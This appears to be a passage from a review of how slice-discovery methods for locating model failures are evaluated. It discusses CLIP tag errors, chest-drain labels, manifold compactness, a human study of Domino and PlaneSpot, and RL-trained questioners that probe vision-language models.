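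| Slice | Images by CLIP's tags | Images by human labels | Error rate by CLIP's tags | Error rate by human labels | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women in hats | 7,393 | 2,947 | 38% | 69% | 61% |
| People in hats without a beard | 12,152 | 6,267 | 33% | 51% | 69% |
| Young people in hats | 12,758 | 6,937 | 34% | 50% | 54% |
| People in hats who are not bald | 15,501 | 9,795 | 32% | 44% | 51% |

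The human labels identify only 2,947 women in hats, so at most 40% of the 7,393 images that CLIP tagged this way can be right. CLIP's tags still showed that hats were a problem, but they greatly understated it. The worst slice by these tags was pale-skinned people in hats, which is misleading because CLIP recognizes pale skin poorly.

The last column of the table shows an attempt to correct for wrong tags. If the model's errors don't depend on the tagger's errors, then

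true error rate = [ e₁ × q + e₀ × (p − 1) ] / (p + q − 1)

where e₁ and e₀ are the error rates on tagged and untagged images, p is the share of tagged images that have the property, and q the share of untagged images that don't. People have to estimate p and q by checking a sample, for which Gannamaneni and colleagues used 60 images per attribute.

The correction helped, as the seven worst slices after correction included the six worst by human labels. But it overcorrected for people without a beard, and it becomes unstable when only a small share of tagged images are tagged correctly. In the example with 10,000 images, that share is 16%, and a sample of 60 tagged images would estimate it with a standard error of almost five points. An estimate one standard error too low would put the corrected error rate at 81% instead of 60%, and an estimate one standard error too high would put it at 49%.

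Gannamaneni and colleagues also simulated 200,000 examples with tags of varying quality. A search on the raw tags found nearly all the weak slices when over 80% of the positive tags were right, but only a few when 10–40% were right. Correcting for the tags' error rates recovered most of the missed slices but also produced more false alarms.

### A classifier that labels chest drains

Researchers who study how models rely on chest drains need to know which X-rays show one. CheXpert, a collection of 224,314 X-rays, doesn't record this.

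In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (September 2026), Kina and Petersen trained a classifier on a hand-labelled subset and used it to label drains in all of CheXpert's frontal X-rays. Its AUC was 0.84, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.10 either way because the test set had only 60 images. The test set was balanced between X-rays with and without a drain.

The hand-made labels apparently come from *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), for which two data science students with no medical imaging experience marked the drains. They worked independently, discussed the images they disagreed on, and discarded those they couldn't agree on.

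Kina and Petersen kept only X-rays that scored below the 10th or above the 90th percentile of the classifier's scores on its validation set. Discarding the uncertain cases should reduce the number of wrong labels, but the AUC of 0.84 doesn't show how many remain, because it was measured on a test set that included uncertain cases. The cut-offs are also relative, so they select the images that the classifier ranks highest and lowest, however often it is wrong about them.

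The selection also changes what the benchmark tests. X-rays with a faint or partly hidden drain are probably among those discarded, so the remaining images mostly show a clear drain or none. Kina and Petersen found that an ordinary model had an AUC of 0.23 when collapsed lungs had no drain and healthy lungs had one, far worse than guessing. The model and the drain classifier were both DenseNet-121 networks, so the test probably contains many drains that this type of network detects easily. The model could rely less on drains across all X-rays.

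Their main result doesn't depend entirely on these labels. Adjusting the model's scores separately for patients with and without a drain raised the AUC from 0.23 to 0.73. The adjustment also performed best on SIIM-ACR, where another team had added drain labels to some images.

Two teams have labelled drains in ChestX-ray14. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a classifier trained on MIMIC-CXR, using training labels taken from words such as "chest tubes" in the radiologists' reports. With the classifier's labels for ChestX-ray14, the researchers closely reproduced Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' 2019 finding. This suggests that the classifier's labels are good on average, though many individual ones could still be wrong.

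Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023) provide a more direct check in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*. Two of them, with no medical training, studied guides to reading X-rays and labelled 3,543 images for drains. A detector trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.90 against a radiologist's labels that the annotators had not seen, but a different network, a ResNet, trained on the same labels reached only 0.62. Cheplygina and colleagues recommend non-expert labels for training but warn against using them to claim that one algorithm is better than another.

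### When the labeller and the model share a weakness

Tagging errors are most misleading when the tagger fails on the same images as the model under test. Suppose 100 photographs show pedestrians in deep shadow, and the model fails to detect the pedestrians in 60 of them. If the tagger fails to tag 50 of those 60 but only 5 of the other 40, it tags 45 photographs, and the model is wrong on 10 of them. The model's error rate appears to be 22%, when it is 60% across all 100 photographs, even though every tag applied is correct.

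Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the tagger's errors and the model's errors are not always independent. Their full equation has terms for this dependence, but they left those terms out of the search because estimating them takes so much human labour, especially for combinations of properties.

A slice-discovery method can also share a model with the labeller. If CLIP made a benchmark's slice labels, methods that search CLIP's embedding, such as Domino, would have an advantage. A secondary test on GESD had a similar overlap. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Pro to judge whether each method's proposed slices matched the human ones in meaning, and it accepted 74% of GH-ESD's but only 36% of HiBug2's. Gemini had also written GH-ESD's descriptions, so it may have been more likely to accept them. The precision-at-10 scores are better evidence because they rely on labels that people checked.

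To find a shared weakness, people have to check untagged images as well as tagged ones. If the 100 photographs of pedestrians in shadow were part of a set of 10,000, the 55 that the tagger missed would be among 9,955 untagged images. A random check of 60 untagged images would most likely find none of the 55.

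## Can slice-discovery methods be compared without slice labels?

The simplest score that needs no slice labels is the model's error rate on the images a method returns. According to Plumb and colleagues, the papers introducing Spotlight and Barlow evaluated them by the error rate or size of the returned sets. But any random sample of the model's mistakes would also have an error rate of 100%.

The error rate on the returned images can mislead even when they share a property. In the earlier example, the model is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people, but the error rate is 100% if a method returns only the mistakes. The method selects those photographs because the model got them wrong, so they don't show how the model does on the others. More data doesn't remove this selection effect, since with 1,000 photographs the method could return 100 mistakes and the error rate would still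 be 100%.

### Counting links between neighbours

Yu and colleagues proposed manifold compactness, a measure of coherence that needs only an embedding. They link each example to its k nearest neighbours, with k = 10 in their experiments, and count the links that stay inside the proposed slice:

compactness = (links from members of the slice to other members) / (number of members)

The result is the average number of a member's nearest neighbours that are also in the slice, so it lies between 0 and k.

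Suppose an embedding places six photographs on a line. Three cats (A, B, C) are at 0, 1 and 3, and three boats (D, E, F) are at 10, 11 and 13. With k = 2, each photograph links to the other two of its own kind.

| Proposed slice | Links inside it | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 2.00 |
| A, B, D | 2 | 0.67 |
| A, D | 0 | 0.00 |
| all six | 12 | 2.00 |

The whole dataset always gets the highest possible score, so a comparison is fair only between slices of the same size. Yu and colleagues therefore take the same number of images from every method. Even with equal sizes, compactness can't detect that a method has merged two unrelated failures, a common problem in SpotCheck. In the last row, for example, cats and boats together score as high as cats alone.

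To test compactness, Yu and colleagues checked whether it rises as a group becomes more specific. In random samples of 150 CelebA images per group, it was 0.13 for women, 0.35 for blond people and 0.38 for blond women. Variance, a simpler measure that should fall as a group becomes more specific, was higher for blond men (39.6) than for all blond people (36.2). This supports compactness over variance, but hair colour and sex are easy to see in a portrait, and other properties may be harder for an embedding to represent.

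### How MCSD searches for compact slices

Yu and colleagues' slice-discovery method, MCSD, looks for images that have a high loss and many links to each other. It gives each image a weight w between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights that maximize

Σ_i w_i l_i + λ Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j q_ij

where l_i is the model's loss on image i, and q_ij is 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. The researcher limits the total weight to a small share of the data, such as 5%, and the images with the largest weights form the slice. To find another slice, MCSD removes the first and searches again.

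The setting λ (lambda) controls how much the links count. In the example, suppose the slice can hold three photographs, and the loss is 1 on each cat, 2 on boat D and 0 on the other boats. The slice A, B, D scores 4 + 2λ, and the three cats score 3 + 6λ. MCSD therefore picks the three cats over A, B, D if λ is above 0.25.

MCSD needs only the loss, so it also works for tasks other than classification. For a pedestrian detector run on street scenes, it returned a slice of photographs taken at night. The detector's average precision was 53.8% on this slice and 71.4% overall.

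### Does compactness agree with slice labels?

Yu and colleagues computed compactness on dcbench, where they could compare it with scores based on slice labels.

| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Noisy-label slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 6.22 | 7.81 | 8.71 |
| Domino | 4.14 | 4.06 | 5.53 |
| Spotlight | 4.78 | 2.67 | 4.20 |
| PlaneSpot | 2.93 | 1.59 | 3.30 |

On rare and noisy-label slices, compactness ranks the four methods in the same order as precision-at-10. On correlation slices, Domino and Spotlight swap places.

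This evidence is encouraging but weak. MCSD searches for compact slices, so its first place is unsurprising. The other three methods have only six possible orders, so their rankings could easily match once or twice by chance. A stronger test would check whether the method with the more compact slice also has the higher precision in each of the 886 settings.

The scores are also hard to compare across datasets. Domino's compactness on rare slices is lower than Spotlight's on correlation slices, but its precision-at-10 is much higher.

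Yu and colleagues searched CelebA, with no planted failure, for a slice of blond people whom a model labels as not blond. The model correctly labeled 76.4% of blond people overall.

| Method | Accuracy on its slice | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 26.3% | 5.71 |
| MCSD | 33.8% | 8.09 |
| Domino | 34.6% | 6.07 |
| PlaneSpot | 68.4% | 2.92 |

Each slice holds 5% of the images, so a random slice would have a compactness of about 0.5. Spotlight does best on error rate, and MCSD does best on compactness. All the images sampled from MCSD's slice showed men, compared with only slightly more than half of those sampled from Domino's.

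CelebA's labels confirm that blond men are a failing slice. The model's worst-group accuracy was 37.8%, which matches 68 correct predictions for the 180 blond men in the test set. MCSD's slice therefore gives a fair estimate of how badly the model does on the whole group. One reason is that Yu and colleagues picked the test images without using the model's errors on them. They searched the validation set, then trained a small classifier to find similar test images from their embeddings.

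They also tested whether knowing the slices helps repair the model. They added validation images that matched MCSD's two slices, including blond men, to the training set. Worst-group accuracy rose to 59.8%, compared with 42.4% when they added the same number of random images. This shows that the slices are useful for repair, but the experiment needed CelebA's sex labels and didn't include slices found by other methods.

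### When a method optimizes the score

A method that searches for compact slices has an advantage when researchers score it by compactness. On CelebA, tuning increased this advantage. Yu and colleagues chose the λ that gave MCSD the highest compactness on held-out validation data, provided that accuracy on the slice was well below average. Compactness was 8.09 with the chosen value, λ = 2, but 4.85 with λ = 1, the value they used on dcbench. The lower score would have put MCSD behind both Domino and Spotlight.

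MCSD optimizes compactness, so its lead on that score on CelebA is not independent evidence that it is better. Its results on dcbench are more convincing because it also had the highest precision-at-10 there, which it doesn't optimize.

Compactness is more informative about methods that don't optimize it, but it doesn't rank those consistently either. For images of ill patients in CheXpert, PlaneSpot scored 3.66 and Domino 1.53, the reverse of their order on CelebA.

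The measure also depends on the embedding. Yu and colleagues used CLIP for images, and MCSD returned frontal X-rays of ill patients and side views of healthy ones from CheXpert. The view changes the whole image, while a chest drain takes up only a small part, so CLIP may well place X-rays with the same view close together whether or not they show a drain. A slice of collapsed lungs without a drain could then have low compactness, although a radiologist would easily see what the images share.

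When Yu and colleagues ran MCSD on CelebA with two other embeddings, its compactness for blond people was 7.22 and 8.77, still the highest. This suggests the search works with different embeddings, but it doesn't show whether the measure ranks methods reliably. To test that, researchers could recompute compactness for each method's same slices in another embedding and see whether the ranking changes.

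Konforti and colleagues use a different label-free score to decide which of CB-SLICE's slices a developer should inspect first:

score = ρ × ½ × [ M + (1 + C) / 2 ]

M measures how consistently the model predicts the same wrong class, C is the average similarity of the members to the centre of the slice, and ρ lowers the score of very small slices. Merging two distant groups would lower C, so this score can detect a problem that compactness misses. M is less useful when there are only two classes. The model predicts "landbird" for every waterbird it misclassifies, so any set of misclassified waterbirds gets the highest possible M.

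### Asking people where the model fails

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether slices help people form correct beliefs about a model. They trained an image classifier on COCO without planting any failures. They used Domino and PlaneSpot to search for slices of images in which the model had missed an aeroplane, a train, a giraffe, skis or broccoli. As a baseline, they also made sets of randomly chosen mistakes.

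The three conditions each produced four slices per object, for 60 slices in total. Fifteen computer-science students each saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they saw 20 images with the model's errors marked, described one group on which they thought the model failed, and selected the images that matched their description. Three students described each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses.

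To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank images by how well they fitted the description. They inspected the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was more than 20 points lower than on a comparison sample of images of the same object.

They left out the 44 hypotheses for which they found fewer than 15 matching images. Of the rest, 73% were correct with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with a baseline of random mistakes. Only the difference between Domino and the baseline was statistically significant. The uncertainty is probably larger than the reported standard errors of 7 to 8 points, because several hypotheses described the same slice.

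Domino's result is more credible than most in this literature because the researchers who tested it had also developed PlaneSpot, the method it beat. People were right 73% of the time with Domino and 35% of the time after looking at random mistakes, so only the difference can be attributed to Domino.

### Coherent slices can suggest the wrong failure

On average, participants found that 12.9 of the 20 images matched their description with Domino, 12.8 with PlaneSpot and 8.8 with random mistakes. By this measure, slices from Domino and PlaneSpot were almost equally coherent, although the two methods' shares of correct hypotheses differed by 24 percentage points.

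Coherence didn't predict correctness for individual hypotheses either. Among those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the selection effect. A method can return images that all fit a description and were all misclassified, even if the model does well on most other images that fit the description.

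This is also a reason to be careful with manifold compactness, which measures how similar the returned images are to each other. A compact slice may be easy to describe even if the model doesn't underperform on images that fit the description. However, Johnson and colleagues counted matching images rather than links in an embedding, and they didn't test MCSD, so their study doesn't show how often this happens with compact slices.

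People also interpreted the same images differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three descriptions differed for 30%. In one case of agreement, everyone described the slice as "broccoli on pizza". Several participants wanted to see more than the 20 images on the screen, and one wanted to search the dataset to test a description.

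Finding matching images is also difficult because CLIP tends to select clear views of an object, which are easier for the model to recognize. The model recognized broccoli in 88% of the images closest to "a photo of broccoli" but in only 58% of all broccoli images. Johnson and colleagues therefore repeated the check in two other ways, both of which compared selected images with the whole class. The first used the same matching images, and the second used images that fitted the participant's description better than the name of the object.

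| How they checked the hypotheses | Random mistakes | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's matches against a CLIP sample of the object | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| CLIP's matches against the whole class | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Images closer to the description than to the object's name, against the whole class | 48% | 67% | 89% |

Domino came first in every version, so the ranking is more reliable than any one percentage. The check was also not fully independent of the search, because the matching images came from the same test set that the methods had searched. Some of those images may have been among the mistakes that led to the hypothesis.

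### Testing a hypothesis on fresh images

A stricter version of this procedure keeps the images used for the search separate from those used for the test:

1. Search one part of the data for groups of mistakes.
2. Describe what the images in each group have in common.
3. Collect matching images from another part of the data, without looking at the model's answers.
4. Compare the model's accuracy on those images with its accuracy on the rest.

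In the zebra example, if the developer collected 40 new photographs of zebras with people, the model would probably get about 36 right. The developer would then know that the model does not always fail on such photographs. This test works for any method whose slices a person can describe, whichever embedding the method searched.

Checking a hypothesis requires enough matching images, which are hard to find for the small slices that often matter most. Some of the 44 hypotheses that Johnson and colleagues couldn't check may describe such slices. A small sample can also make a false hypothesis look true. If a model's true accuracy is 70% both on a group and overall, its measured accuracy on 15 images from the group will be more than 20 points too low about 5% of the time.

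The procedure can confirm a failure, but it can't show how many failures a method has missed. Suppose one method leads to two hypotheses, both correct, and another leads to ten, of which seven are correct. The first has a higher share of correct hypotheses, but the second has found more failures. Neither result gives a discovery rate, because nobody knows how many failing slices the model has.

Because people had already labelled the slices in GESD, Zhang and colleagues could use Gemini to estimate what share of them GH-ESD's 102 descriptions covered in meaning. The estimate was 90%. Without those labels, the researchers could still have tested each description, but they could not have calculated that percentage.

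### Searching for failures with another model

A model can also generate new test questions instead of searching a fixed set of mistakes. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, trained one vision-language model to question another about 1,000 COCO images. A third model checked whether each question was valid and whether the answer was wrong. The first model received a reward for each valid question that the second answered wrongly, and a larger reward if the question differed from earlier ones.

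The model under test, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, wrongly answered 47.6% of the valid questions from the trained questioner, compared with 32.2% of those from an untrained one. For these results, Jain and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge because it had played no part in the training. They also collected five human judgments on each question in a sample. Gemini agreed with people 80% of the time on whether a question was valid and 75% of the time on whether the answer was wrong.

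They consider this strong agreement, but it leaves the actual failure rates uncertain. If Gemini misjudged a quarter of the right answers and a quarter of the wrong ones, a measured rate of 32.2% would correspond to a true rate of about 14%, and 47.6% to about 45%. The trained questioner would still be ahead. But if Gemini made more mistakes on complicated questions, part of the questioner's lead could come from those mistakes.

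*VLTest* (2026) reports a more selective check for wrong answers that occur only when an image and its accompanying text change together. The check also tests each change separately, and it rejected 22.5% of the candidate failures. Measured against human labels, the automatic judge's precision was between 88.8% and 94.6% on the failures reported by the main version of the method.

Failure rate was a poor score for Jain and colleagues' questioner, as it is for slice discovery. When they removed both rewards for variety, the failure rate rose to 66.7%, but the questioner relied on a few templates, such as questions beginning "How many". The number of skills its questions tested fell from 126 to 108. Even the full system missed six skills, including cloud detection, that appeared in questions from simpler methods. The researchers could identify these gaps only because another method had covered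 them.

The failure rate for a single skill also depends on which questioner generates the questions. An 8-billion-parameter model wrongly answered 40.7% of the traffic-sign questions from a small questioner and 59.0% of those from a larger one. Both questioners had been trained to generate questions that the model gets wrong, so neither percentage measures how often it misreads traffic signs in ordinary use. To estimate that, someone would have to write new traffic-sign questions without knowing which ones the model fails.
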